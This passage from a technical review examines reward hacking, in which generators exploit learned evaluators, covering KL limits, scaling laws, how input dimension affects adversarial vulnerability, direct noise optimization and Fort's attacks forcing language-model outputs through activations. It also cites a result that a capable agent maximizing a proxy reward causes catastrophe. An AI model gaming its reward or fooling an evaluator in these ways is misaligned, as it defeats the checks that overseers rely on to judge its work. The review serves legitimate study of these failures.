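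The limit applies to the evaluator's score, and true quality can be much worse. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyzes evaluators with deliberate errors. If the evaluator reverses the ranking of the very best answers, results look acceptable at low KL and then collapse as KL grows. At a fixed penalty strength, KL is the same whatever errors the evaluator makes, so KL alone cannot reveal exploitation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true quality changes direction at most once as KL increases, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a softer version of best-of-N and finds that an intermediate strength of selection works best when the evaluator makes errors.

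Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their model each possible answer has a true quality drawn independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation s, and the evaluator learns from M comparisons. They proved that the gain in true quality is at most

s√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that would suit a given prompt. Even with p = 1, the 137,000 comparisons behind ImageReward would support a gain of only about 5 standard deviations, and ten times as many would raise this to 5.4. That figure is only illustrative, because in the model a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside it, whereas real evaluators generalise from one picture to another.

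Their experiments support the slow growth with data. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard, they trained evaluators with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score each could deliver rose roughly with √(log M). For the smallest evaluator, this explained 99.2% of the variation, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weak there and somewhat stronger for the larger evaluators.

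*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also states the limit in terms of information, proving that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing a stand-in reward unless an astronomical number of bits went into specifying that reward. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a crude reward can improve on the status quo.

### The same question for images

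Image researchers disagree about whether a KL limit reduces exploitation or only postpones it. In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, however, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that a generator trained with a well-chosen penalty kept its image quality and diversity while reaching the same high reward as one trained without a penalty, though it needed longer training. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained the same model and an older one, and they agree with Gao and colleagues. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it produced pictures with similar faults once they had reached similar rewards.

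Liang and colleagues judged their results by how the pictures looked, while Liu, Liu and colleagues used four automatic scorers, which could miss a shared fault. The strength of the penalty may also explain the disagreement, since Liu, Liu and colleagues tuned it to keep KL small and nearly constant. Both groups used policy-gradient methods, so neither result directly answers the question for reward-gradient training.

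*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) does include reward-gradient methods. It plots how well images match their prompts, and how much the images vary, against the score that training is raising. DRaFT and a similar method, ReFL, reached high aesthetic scores, but their images matched the prompts much less well and varied much less. SQDF, the paper's own method, preserved more prompt match and variety at the same score when the target was HPSv2. Such plots avoid the problem of comparing KL across optimizers, and they would also suit a comparison of output sizes.

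None of these experiments varied output dimension on its own. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the evaluator and the policy, the amount of data and the KL penalty. Aouad and colleagues varied the data, the size of the evaluator and the label noise, and the image researchers compared training methods. In the theory, the closest thing to a dimension is the maximum answer length, which Razin and colleagues include in the constant of their bound. A direct test would train generators at several picture sizes against evaluators with the same spread of ordinary scores, then compare the loss of true quality at equal steps, at equal KL and at equal score. Without such a test, the case for an effect of output dimension under a Euclidean or KL limit depends on whether ‖g‖₂ grows with the number of inputs in trained networks.

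## Whether larger inputs make trained networks easier to fool

A generator's output is its evaluator's input, so the effect of output dimension depends on how the evaluator's gradient changes as its input grows. The formula εmn assumes that the average gradient entry, m, stays the same as n grows. If m shrank in proportion to 1/n, the gain would not depend on n, so larger outputs would be no easier to exploit even under a per-coordinate budget. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues worked out how m behaves before training and then measured it in trained networks.

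### One neuron with many inputs

A neuron computes a linear score of its n inputs, using weights that are set at random before training. If each input has variance 1 and each weight has variance v, the output has variance nv. In a deep network this scaling repeats at every layer, so the numbers become unusably large if nv is far above 1, and the signal shrinks toward zero if nv is far below 1. Developers therefore set v = 1/n, which keeps the output's variance at 1.

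A weight with variance 1/n has a typical size of 1/√n. The neuron's gradient is just its list of weights, so, up to a constant factor,

‖g‖₁ ≈ n × 1/√n = √n

‖g‖₂ ≈ √(n × 1/n) = 1.

The gain under a per-coordinate budget is then about ε√n, and the gain under a Euclidean budget doesn't depend on n. From a Humanoid action to a CLIP image, the gain under a per-coordinate budget grows by a factor of 94 instead of nearly 9,000, which is much smaller but still large.

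### Deep networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same law holds for deep networks of ReLU units under five assumptions:

- Each ReLU blocks its signal half the time, independently of the weights.
- The units form layers, and no path from input to output crosses a layer twice.
- Each weight has mean zero and variance 2/d, where d is the number of connections into its unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent.
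- Weights into the same unit are uncorrelated.

Under these assumptions, the 2-norm of each output's gradient does not depend on n. If every input also has the same pattern of connections to the output, each gradient entry has a typical size of 1/√n, and the 1-norm grows as √n. Standard initialization satisfies the last three assumptions by design, and the first is usually a good approximation. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, also meet the condition on connections, except near the picture's edges.

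The proof starts from the derivative of the output with respect to one input, which is a sum over all the paths between them, with each path contributing the product of its weights. When we square this sum and average over the random weights, the cross terms vanish and only the squared products remain. At a unit with d incoming connections, the squared weight averages 2/d, and the even chance that the ReLU blocks the signal reduces this to 1/d. A random walk backwards from the output, which picks one of the d incoming connections at each unit with equal probability, takes a particular path with a probability that is the same product of 1/d terms. The expected squared derivative for an input therefore equals the probability that the walk ends there, and these probabilities add up to 1 however many inputs the network has.

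The same reasoning applies to a critic that takes the Humanoid's 348 state readings and 17 action values together at its first layer. Only 17 of its 365 inputs are action values, so before training the action's share of the gradient has a 2-norm of about 0.22. In a picture scorer whose only numerical input is the picture, the whole gradient goes to the picture. Training then rescales the gradient to fit real rewards.

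Average pooling, a layer that replaces each group of *a* units with their mean, is an exception to the law. Its weights are fixed at 1/*a*, smaller than the typical 1/√*a* of random weights, so each such layer divides the gradient's 2-norm by √*a*. In theory, if a network shrank the picture to a single position by average pooling alone, its gradient's 1-norm would not grow with *n*. In CIFAR-10 experiments, networks with average pooling were harder to fool than the alternatives, but by much less than the theory predicts. Their gradients had grown about tenfold during training.

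### Enlarged photographs

Trained weights need not satisfy any of these assumptions, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the law on CIFAR-10. They enlarged its images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, which raised n from 3,072 to 196,608 without adding information. The convolutional networks they trained at each size all had the same number of parameters, with filters spread out to cover similar parts of the scene. The attack could change each value by at most 0.08% of its range.

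On test images, the gradient's 1-norm grew in line with √n and the networks became easier to fool, although their accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size. A network that averaged each block of copied pixels would have avoided the problem, because it would have split each original gradient entry equally among the copies and kept the 1-norm constant, but ordinary training did not produce such a network. The growth also supports the premise that the gradient is spread over many coordinates, since a few dominant entries could not easily produce it.

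On the training images, by contrast, the gradients shrank during training and ended up about the same at every size. The researchers suggest that away from their training data, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had at initialization. If reward models do this too, reward-gradient training could exploit them more easily, because the generator's new pictures are not in the reward model's training data. After about 50 epochs, further training made the networks slightly more accurate on test images, but their gradients on those images kept growing. Training a reward model longer to gain a little accuracy may therefore make it easier to exploit.

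Adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, made vulnerability depend less on n and, when strong enough, removed the dependence. For small attacks, it is equivalent to penalizing the norm of the gradient, much as Liu, Yang and colleagues did. Moderate adversarial training hardly affected accuracy, which began to fall at about the strength where the dependence on size had nearly disappeared. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was the same at every size, as if the networks had learned from adversarial training to shrink the images back to 32 pixels first.

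Copied pixels are artificial, so the researchers repeated the test with about 80,000 real photographs from the ImageNet collection, each 256 pixels a side. They sorted these into 12 broad classes and made smaller versions. Vulnerability depended on size in essentially the same way. But adversarial training gave a better trade-off at full size than on the smaller versions, so a robust network can benefit from real detail that would be lost if the input were shrunk as a defence.

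*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports tests on resized versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Networks generally became less robust as the images grew. Under all but one of the attacks, they also became less robust when the images were too small.

### Real pictures at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. Their VegSeed set has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

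At each resolution they used four network designs: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a classifier built on CLIP. They trained each design without a defence, with adversarial training, and with each of two defences that clean up the input, JPEG compression and denoising. This makes 16 networks per resolution and dataset, or 192 in all. For each correctly classified picture, they searched for the smallest change that would alter the label. They recorded the mean squared change per input value enough to fool the network on 90% of these pictures.

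The table gives this figure for the most robust network at each resolution. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the product of n and the mean squared change.

| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Fall | Distance, 64 pixels | Distance, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000315 | 0.0000566 | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
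| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.00000328 | 22-fold | 0.9 | 1.3 |

On all three datasets, fooling a network took a smaller change per input value when the pictures were larger, but the effect was weaker than the square-root law predicts. If the gradient's 2-norm doesn't depend on n, the number of input values, the same total distance should fool a network at any picture size. Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies n by 39, from 12,288 to 480,000, so the mean squared change should fall 39-fold. It fell only 6- to 22-fold, so the Euclidean distance needed to fool the most robust networks rose with picture size.

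Those networks are not ideal for testing the law, since nearly all were adversarially trained, which weakens the dependence on n. The best architecture also changed between resolutions. On VegSeed it was EfficientNet at 64 pixels and ResNet-50 at the other sizes, and the mean squared change fell almost 7-fold between 64 and 128 pixels but only 2.3-fold between 128 and 400.

The results are more mixed when each kind of network is considered separately. On Food-30, the fall ranged from about 5-fold to 28-fold across the 16 combinations of design and defence, so the total distance rose for every one. On ResynthDB, the fall exceeded 39-fold for 7 of the 16 combinations, so their total distance shrank too. The largest fall was 342-fold, for a MobileNet with adversarial training. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger when a task relies on weak cues, as identifying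 an image's generator does. A reward model that judges faint visual flaws may be more like that task than like recognising food.

They also tested targeted attacks, which have to produce a particular wrong answer. These are closer to reward-gradient training, where the optimizer pushes the score in one chosen direction. Averaged over target classes, targeted attacks needed 2 to 4 times the mean squared change of ordinary attacks. They also became easier as inputs grew, with the change needed falling by a factor of 7 to 26 from 64 to 400 pixels.

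### The CLIP classifier

The results for CLIP are especially relevant because many image reward models start from it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues kept CLIP's image encoder frozen and trained only a small classifier on top. Software resized each picture to 224 by 224 pixels before it reached the encoder, so the encoder had the same weights and the same number of inputs (150,528) at all four resolutions. The square-root law therefore gives no reason to expect the encoder's gradient to change. Without a defence, however, the mean squared change that fooled the classifier fell 6.5-fold on Food-30 and 26-fold on ResynthDB.

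The detail in the pictures may explain this. Enlarging a 64-pixel picture to 224 pixels doesn't restore lost detail, so the classifier has to learn from coarse features. With a 400-pixel original it can use finer features, which may be easier to disturb. Alternatively, the attack may change the picture before it is resized. A 64-pixel original has only 12,288 numbers to change, and enlarging it spreads each change over several neighbouring pixels. That would limit the attacker without making the network more robust. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because resizing shrinks both 256-pixel and 400-pixel pictures, yet the change needed to fool the network still fell from the smaller size to the larger, by a factor of 1.8 on Food-30 and 2.6 on ResynthDB.

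Resizing also affects which n is relevant to a reward model. A scorer that shrinks a 512×512 picture to 224×224 has a gradient with 786,432 entries. But if it shrinks the picture by averaging, this only spreads each of the 150,528 entries at the smaller size over several pixels, and the 1-norm stays the same. So a generator that makes larger pictures for the same scorer shouldn't exploit it any faster for that reason, though a scorer with a larger input might be more vulnerable.

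### Does high-dimensional space make networks easy to fool?

A rival to the square-root law explains the vulnerability by the geometry of high-dimensional space rather than by the network. It relies on a phenomenon called concentration of measure. All possible pictures form a cube, with each number in a picture between 0 and 1. For any region that fills half of this cube, at least 99.3% of the cube lies within a distance of 1 from the region, whatever its shape and however many dimensions the cube has. That distance is tiny for a Stable Diffusion picture, whose cube has a diagonal of 887.

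Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this kind of geometry to show that even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples when the data lie on concentric high-dimensional spheres. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to pictures. Suppose a classifier assigns a class to no more than half of the cube, and the probability density of that class's pictures never exceeds U. In the corrected form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give, the theorem says that a random picture from the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

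1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

This applies to every possible classifier, so no method of training could avoid it. If U stays fixed, a given distance works equally well at any n, and the mean squared change should again fall 39-fold between 64 and 400 pixels, so we can't use the rate of decline to decide which explanation is right. The two differ more under a per-coordinate budget, where the square-root law predicts a strong effect but this theorem's bound is too weak to be useful for most values of U, because ε has to be below 1.

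The weak point is U, which equals 1 if a class's pictures are spread evenly over the cube. Real pictures occupy a minute part of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how small that part is by fitting a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its pictures vary most, and wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn). For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96. It also rose for the other two datasets. So the volume shrinks at least exponentially as n grows, and U must grow at least as fast as the volume shrinks.

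With U this large, the theorem guarantees an adversarial example only if the mean squared change is greater than about λ/π. That threshold is 0.25 even for the smallest VegSeed pictures. The mean squared difference between two pictures of random noise is only 1/6 on average, so the guarantee doesn't cover small changes. The volumes are rough estimates, since a few hundred photographs can't fill a box with thousands of dimensions, and the researchers had to add tens of thousands of rotated, cropped and filtered copies. But the estimates would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the theorem to guarantee adversarial examples at the size of change that fooled these networks.

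This doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues explain, Pal and colleagues (2023) showed that robustness requires a class to occupy a very small volume, but that this is not sufficient, because the classes must also be well separated. Checking that separation is generally impractical for real images.

Shafahi and colleagues doubted that dimension was the main cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels, and proved that if distance ε is enough to fool every possible classifier on the originals, then distance bε is enough when each side is b times as long. The change per pixel is the same, so the larger pictures are not fundamentally easier to attack. But classifiers with ordinary training became much easier to fool as the digits grew, even when the change was measured by Euclidean distance. With adversarial training, the distance needed doubled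 each time the side length doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifiers. Shafahi and colleagues attributed the difference to ordinary training.

They also compared two datasets of nearly equal dimension, MNIST digits enlarged to 56 pixels a side (3,136 numbers) and CIFAR-10 (3,072). CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The content of the pictures can therefore make a large difference even when n hardly changes, so output dimension may not explain every difference between image scorers and robot critics.

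### Data or architecture

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) offers an explanation based on both the data and the network. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is roughly the number of independent ways in which its examples vary. In training, a network learns how to respond to those variations but learns little about changes in any other direction, which Haldar and colleagues call off-manifold. Each extra pixel that adds no useful variation makes more off-manifold changes possible.

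They proved a version of this for fully trained networks with one hidden layer. As the gap between n and the intrinsic dimension grows, the off-manifold change that fools the network shrinks towards zero per coordinate, while its Euclidean length levels off. Experiments on MNIST fit this pattern. As they added grey borders, which contain no information, the Euclidean distance needed to fool a network fell and then levelled off. So the gradient's 2-norm may grow with n up to a point.

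They then trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The number of inputs per image grew 25-fold, from 12,288 to 307,200, but by one estimate the intrinsic dimension rose only from 21 to 23. Accuracy was about 99% at every size, and the networks became easier to fool as the resolution increased.

Under this theory, adversarial training helps because the altered images fill a small region around each original in all n directions, so the gap disappears and the network learns how to respond in each direction. Haldar and colleagues add that covering so many dimensions requires far more data. That could be a serious obstacle for image reward models, which learn from relatively few human comparisons.

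Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned the image to a particular class with high confidence. They then measured the effective number of dimensions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower figures, though even the most robust had about 250.

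They ran the same procedure on CLIP. Real photographs usually score about 0.3 against a simple description. Gradient ascent from noise reached 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom", and the results still looked like noise. The images varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, and in a similar number when the description was a meaningless string of letters. This is close to exploitation of a learned evaluator, with the pixels free to move independently. However, the dimension count is partly another measure of the network's vulnerability. The images begin as noise, which varies in every dimension, so if a small change is enough to produce a high score, most of that variation will remain.

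In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found that the training method affected the distance from an image to the nearest change of label more than the architecture did, and that adversarial training increased this distance. But both of their main networks were versions of ResNet, so this was a fairly weak test of architecture. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared more varied architectures and left open whether the dependence on n comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the networks themselves.

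Geometry alone does not seem to explain the effect, because adversarial training removed the dependence on n in the enlarged CIFAR-10 images without changing the space they occupy. The effects of the data and the network are harder to separate. Ordinary networks became easier to fool when CIFAR-10 images were enlarged, which added pixels but no detail. With the CLIP encoder, the classifier became easier to fool as the original images became more detailed, even though the encoder always received the same number of pixels. Both the data and the network probably contribute. Haldar and colleagues found that smaller initial weights and weight decay helped only slightly in their simulations, which suggests that initialization is not the whole cause.

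√n predicts the per-coordinate gain better than n does, although some networks were much more or less sensitive to size than √n implies. The case that dimension matters is weaker under a Euclidean or KL limit. The gradient's 2-norm does not depend on n at initialization, and on Food-30, fooling every kind of network took a larger total change to the input at the largest size than at the smallest. The MNIST experiments and some of the ResynthDB networks showed the opposite. All of these networks were classifiers, and the attacks could change every pixel separately, which a generator cannot do.

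## How many output directions the optimizer can move

Each of a generator's parameters, and each number in its input noise, usually affects many pixels at once. The reachable dimension, k, is the number of independent directions in which the optimizer can move the output. If k is much smaller than the output dimension, n, the optimizer may be unable to make many of the small changes that add up in the linear explanation.

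### The gain from one training step

Let J stand for ∂x/∂θ, the matrix that records how each output number responds to each parameter. The score's gradient with respect to the parameters is then Jᵀg, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. A training step of size η changes the parameters by ηJᵀg, which moves the output by about

δ = J(ηJᵀg) = ηJJᵀg.

The score therefore rises by about

gain = g · δ = η‖Jᵀg‖₂².

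A step taken directly on the output would gain η‖g‖₂² instead. Any small output change the parameters can produce is a combination of J's columns, and k is the number of independent columns. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any part of g that is perpendicular to all of these columns, so that part adds nothing to the gain, however steeply the score rises in that direction.

The same formula applies if the optimizer adjusts the generator's noise instead of its parameters, where J is now how the output changes with the noise. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, proved a version that allows for curvature. If the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, each step raises the average score by at least (η − η²L/2) times the average of ‖Jᵀg‖₂². For small steps, this bound is close to the linear gain.

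A control policy can usually move its action in every direction. The last layer of a policy network normally adds an adjustable constant to each action number, so 17 such constants can move a Humanoid's 17 torques independently. An image generator has far more parameters than one picture has pixels, but it uses the same parameters for all its pictures. If it trains on the average score of B pictures, one step changes the score of picture i by about

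(η/B) Σⱼ (Jᵢᵀgᵢ) · (Jⱼᵀgⱼ).

Picture i's own term is never negative, but the other pictures' terms can be. Pictures raise one another's scores when their parameter gradients point in similar directions, and their effects cancel out when the gradients point in opposite directions. Training should therefore favour changes that raise the scores of many pictures, such as stronger colours, over pixel patterns that raise the score of only one.

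### Attacks on a random share of the inputs

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how much an attack weakens when most of the input is fixed. They attacked a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 test images with 150,528 numbers each. For each image, they picked k of those numbers at random and let the attack change only these over 16 gradient steps. They repeated this for different values of k and different perturbation budgets.

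Under a per-coordinate budget, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε · k/n, so an attacker who could change a tenth of the coordinates needed ten times the budget to succeed as often as one who could change them all. Under a Euclidean budget, success depended on ε · √(k/n), and the same attacker needed about three times the budget. The same pattern held for smaller networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

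A linear score explains both results. When the change to each coordinate is limited, the largest possible gain is proportional to the gradient's 1-norm, and a random tenth of the gradient entries has about a tenth of the full 1-norm. When the Euclidean size of the whole change is limited instead, the gain is proportional to the 2-norm, and the same entries have about √0.1, or 32%, of the full 2-norm.

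Godfrey and colleagues also report that attack success dropped significantly only when k/n fell below about 10%. With a generous budget, an attacker has more than enough gain to change the label, so it can lose most of that gain and still succeed. An optimizer raising the linear score doesn't need to change a label, so its gain should fall as soon as it loses any coordinates. Under a per-coordinate budget, losing half of them should halve the gain.

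The gain in these experiments grows in proportion to k, whereas the square-root law says that vulnerability grows with √n. The two are compatible because Godfrey and colleagues kept one trained network and varied how much of its input the attacker could change, while the square-root law compares different networks. If c is the 2-norm of the gradient, a typical entry has size c/√n, and k freely chosen entries give

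gain ≈ εk × c/√n.

For a given network, n is fixed, so the gain is proportional to k. If the attacker can change every input, k equals n and the gain is εc√n.

Under the square-root law, a network with fewer inputs has larger gradient entries, so an attack confined to k dimensions of a larger network gains less than an attack on a network with only k inputs. An attacker who can change 15,053 of 150,528 inputs gains about 39εc, compared with 123εc against a network that has only 15,053 inputs. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of attack are effectively the same, which would be true if both networks had gradient entries of the same average size.

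### When a few directions are enough

An optimizer that knows the gradient g can obtain the whole Euclidean gain by moving along g alone, so random coordinates are a poor choice for it. In *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) define the alignment of a set of directions as the share of the gradient's length that remains after projection onto them. For k random directions, the alignment is about √(k/n), which agrees with Godfrey and colleagues' Euclidean results.

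Attacks within a small set of directions provably succeed if the alignment is high enough, the input is close enough to the boundary between classes, and the gradient doesn't change too quickly. If the alignment is zero and the classifier's score is a convex function, no change in those directions can help the attacker, however large.

Even poor alignment can be enough in high dimensions. Suppose a linear classifier splits Gaussian data with n numbers per example into two equal halves. Dohmatob and colleagues show that a change of length n^(1/4) within a random set of √n directions can flip the label of about 68% of the examples on one side. For an input the size of the CLIP picture, that is a change of length 20 within 388 directions, compared with a length of about 388 for the picture itself. They also cite SimBA, an attack that succeeded more than 98.6% of the time on ImageNet pictures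 while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen numbers out of about 150,000.

The most useful directions for a generator may be those that the gradients of many pictures share. Dohmatob and colleagues collected the gradients of 1,000 examples and found the direction that accounted for most of their variation. It accounted for far more than any other direction in networks ranging from untrained ones to a trained digit classifier. Moving new examples farther along this direction alone changed a rapidly growing share of their labels. A generator that learned one such change could apply it to every prompt, so sharing parameters across prompts may not protect the evaluator much.

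In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) searched each MNIST digit for directions, all at right angles to one another, in which a change with a Euclidean length of at most 5 fooled a network. They found 44 on average for one fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled another. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the original network 99% of the time. For convolutional networks, the corresponding counts were 15 and 2.

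An optimizer that can follow the gradient needs only one of these 25 dimensions. Tramèr and colleagues built their directions from a single gradient, by finding as many perpendicular directions as possible at the same angle to it. If α is the cosine of that angle, at most 1/α² such directions exist. So if a step of length 1 along the gradient is enough to fool a network, a budget of 5 allows an α of 1/5 and therefore 25 directions. The count measures how far the budget exceeds the smallest successful change.

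### An evaluator with one output number

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) compares the size of a network's input with the size of its output. Fort hypothesizes that image classifiers are easy to fool because an attacker controls thousands of input numbers and only needs to change which of a few classes the network picks. Language models allow a test with much larger outputs, because the attacker can try to make the model produce a long passage of text.

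A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers called activations. Fort picked random target passages and adjusted the activations of the first few input tokens to make the model predict each target exactly. The longest passage he could force about half the time grew in proportion to the number of input tokens he controlled. In the Pythia family of models, the activations of one input token controlled between 24 and 128 output tokens. Adjusting only a random fraction of those activations shortened the passage in proportion.

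These models needed about 15 to 25 activation numbers to control one output token. By loose analogy, a similar number of free inputs might be enough to control an evaluator, if setting a score to a precise value takes about as much information as choosing a token. A Humanoid action, with 17 numbers, would be close to that amount, and the CLIP picture would exceed it several thousand times over. Exploitation doesn't require a precise value, however. Any direction in which g is not zero will raise the score, so even Hopper's three action numbers provide enough freedom.

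The hypothesis therefore predicts that every evaluator with a single output number can be exploited, but not how fast. Fort measured how much output an attacker can control after up to 300 optimization steps, not how much the score rises per step. The hypothesis also suggests why a high score might be less informative about a larger output. To first order, fixing the score removes one direction and leaves the other n − 1 free. A picture can change in hundreds of thousands of independent ways without affecting its score, and many of those changes could make it worse.

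### Where image systems lose dimensions

When developers train Stable Diffusion on reward gradients, they normally freeze the decoder, so small changes to the picture have at most 16,384 independent directions, one for each number in the latent. Shrinking the picture to the scorer's 150,528 inputs also removes directions. If this step is linear, at least 635,904 of the picture's 786,432 directions have no effect on the score. The latent is the tighter limit, with about 11% as many numbers as the scorer has inputs.

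Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) limits individual pictures less than its name suggests. It freezes each large weight matrix and trains a correction built from two thin matrices. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a rank-4 correction has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. A hundred such corrections have 800,000, far more than one latent contains. But 49 latents together contain more than 800,000 numbers, so the optimizer can't move every latent number independently across a set of 49 or more pictures.

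The effect of a frozen decoder also differs from that of fixing most of the pixels. Each latent number influences a patch of the picture, so all the pixels can still move, but not independently. A simple model divides the scorer's n inputs into k equal blocks and moves each block as a unit. If the gradient entries within a block have independent random signs, they partly cancel, and their sum is about √(n/k) times as large as one entry. Adding up the k blocks gives

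gain ≈ εk × √(n/k) × c/√n = εc√k.

The square-root law then still applies, with k in place of n. The table compares the gains, assuming c is the same for every evaluator. It gives per-coordinate gains as multiples of εc and Euclidean gains as multiples of ρc, where ρ is the distance allowed.

| What the optimizer can move | Per-coordinate gain | Euclidean gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 150,528 inputs of the CLIP picture | 388 | 1 |
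| 16,384 of those inputs, chosen at random | 42 | 0.33 |
| 16,384 blocks covering all the inputs | 128 | 0.33 |
| All 17 numbers in a Humanoid action | 4.1 | 1 |

In the block model, the latent reduces the picture's advantage over the action from 94-fold to 31-fold under a per-coordinate budget. Under a Euclidean budget, the action gains three times as much as the picture. Whether a real decoder behaves this way depends on how much of the scorer's gradient it can reproduce. Developers train decoders to produce realistic detail, so a decoder may block noise-like patterns that would raise the score. However, it may be especially good at changing colour and texture.

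Salvatore and colleagues ran an experiment on CLIP that closely matches the block model. They used gradient ascent to change a picture of only 32 by 32 pixels, which they enlarged to 224 by 224 before CLIP scored it. The optimizer therefore controlled 3,072 numbers, 2% as many as CLIP takes as input. It still raised CLIP's similarity scores for "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck" to 0.6, as high as when it could change every input. The experiment shows that removing 98% of the dimensions need not prevent exploitation, but it doesn't show how much longer the optimization took, because there was no limit on how far the optimizer could move each number.

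### Moving only the noise

Tang and colleagues studied direct noise optimization (DNO), which leaves the generator unchanged and uses the reward gradient to adjust the random noise behind a single picture over many steps. Each picture therefore gets its own adjustment, without interference from other prompts.

Freezing the generator barely limited the score. Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 5.37 on the LAION aesthetic predictor. DNO, which keeps that model frozen, raised the score to 8.59 within a few minutes per picture. AlignProp, which trains the generator's parameters on the reward gradient, reached 8.94. Generating many pictures for up to ten minutes and keeping the best reached only 6.53.

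A diffusion model can work from its initial noise alone or add fresh noise at every denoising step. Tang and colleagues found that optimizing all the noise raised the score significantly faster than optimizing only the initial noise. They attribute the speed to finer control over the generation process. With 50 steps, the optimizer could adjust about 819,200 numbers, compared with 16,384 for the initial noise alone.

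This comparison looks like evidence that reachable dimension matters, but the finished latent has 16,384 numbers in both cases. The extra noise gives the optimizer more ways to produce the same output directions. If Jₜ records how the output responds to the noise added at step t, then

‖Jᵀg‖₂² = Σₜ ‖Jₜᵀg‖₂²,

where the sum includes the initial noise. No term can be negative, so for a given output and step size, each extra noise vector can only increase the first-order gain. The speed of exploitation can therefore rise even if neither n nor k does.

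The same sum may explain a result in Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), *MIRA*. They kept the number of optimization rounds fixed and increased the number of denoising steps, and DNO's aesthetic scores rose steadily. They treat this rise as a hallmark of reward hacking, but it could also come partly from having more noise to adjust.

DNO can produce pictures that no longer match the prompt. When Tang and colleagues asked for a "black duck" and rewarded brightness (the average pixel value), the duck was white after 50 steps. They trace such failures to noise that random sampling would almost never produce. For example, Gaussian noise with 16,384 numbers nearly always has a length close to 128, so a generator has not been trained on noise close to zero and may handle it badly.

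The remedy penalizes implausible noise. It splits the noise into small groups of numbers and checks whether their averages and correlations are typical of Gaussian noise, repeating the check with the numbers in many random orders. In the brightness tests, the penalty slowed the rise in reward slightly and kept the pictures much closer to their prompts. When DNO optimized the aesthetic score, the penalty had no significant effect on how fast the score rose, but it stopped two other learned scores, HPSv2 and PickScore, from falling.

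### Why nearby noise can give distant pictures

Keeping the noise plausible does not guarantee a similar picture, because two independent samples of Gaussian noise are both plausible yet usually produce unrelated pictures. Zhai and colleagues argue that limiting how far the noise moves from its starting point is also insufficient, because a small change in noise can cause a large change in the picture.

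Their proof uses a toy generator that works on a single number. Each of its T steps multiplies the number by a constant a, greater than 1, and adds fresh Gaussian noise with variance σ². With a = 1.1 and 50 steps, a small difference between two starting values grows 117-fold in the average output. The KL divergence between the two output distributions is

KL = (z₁ − z₂)² × a^(2T)(a² − 1) / (2σ²(a^(2T) − 1)),

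where z₁ and z₂ are the starting values. For many steps this is close to (z₁ − z₂)²(a² − 1)/(2σ²), so a large enough a can make the divergence as large as we like for any given difference in noise.
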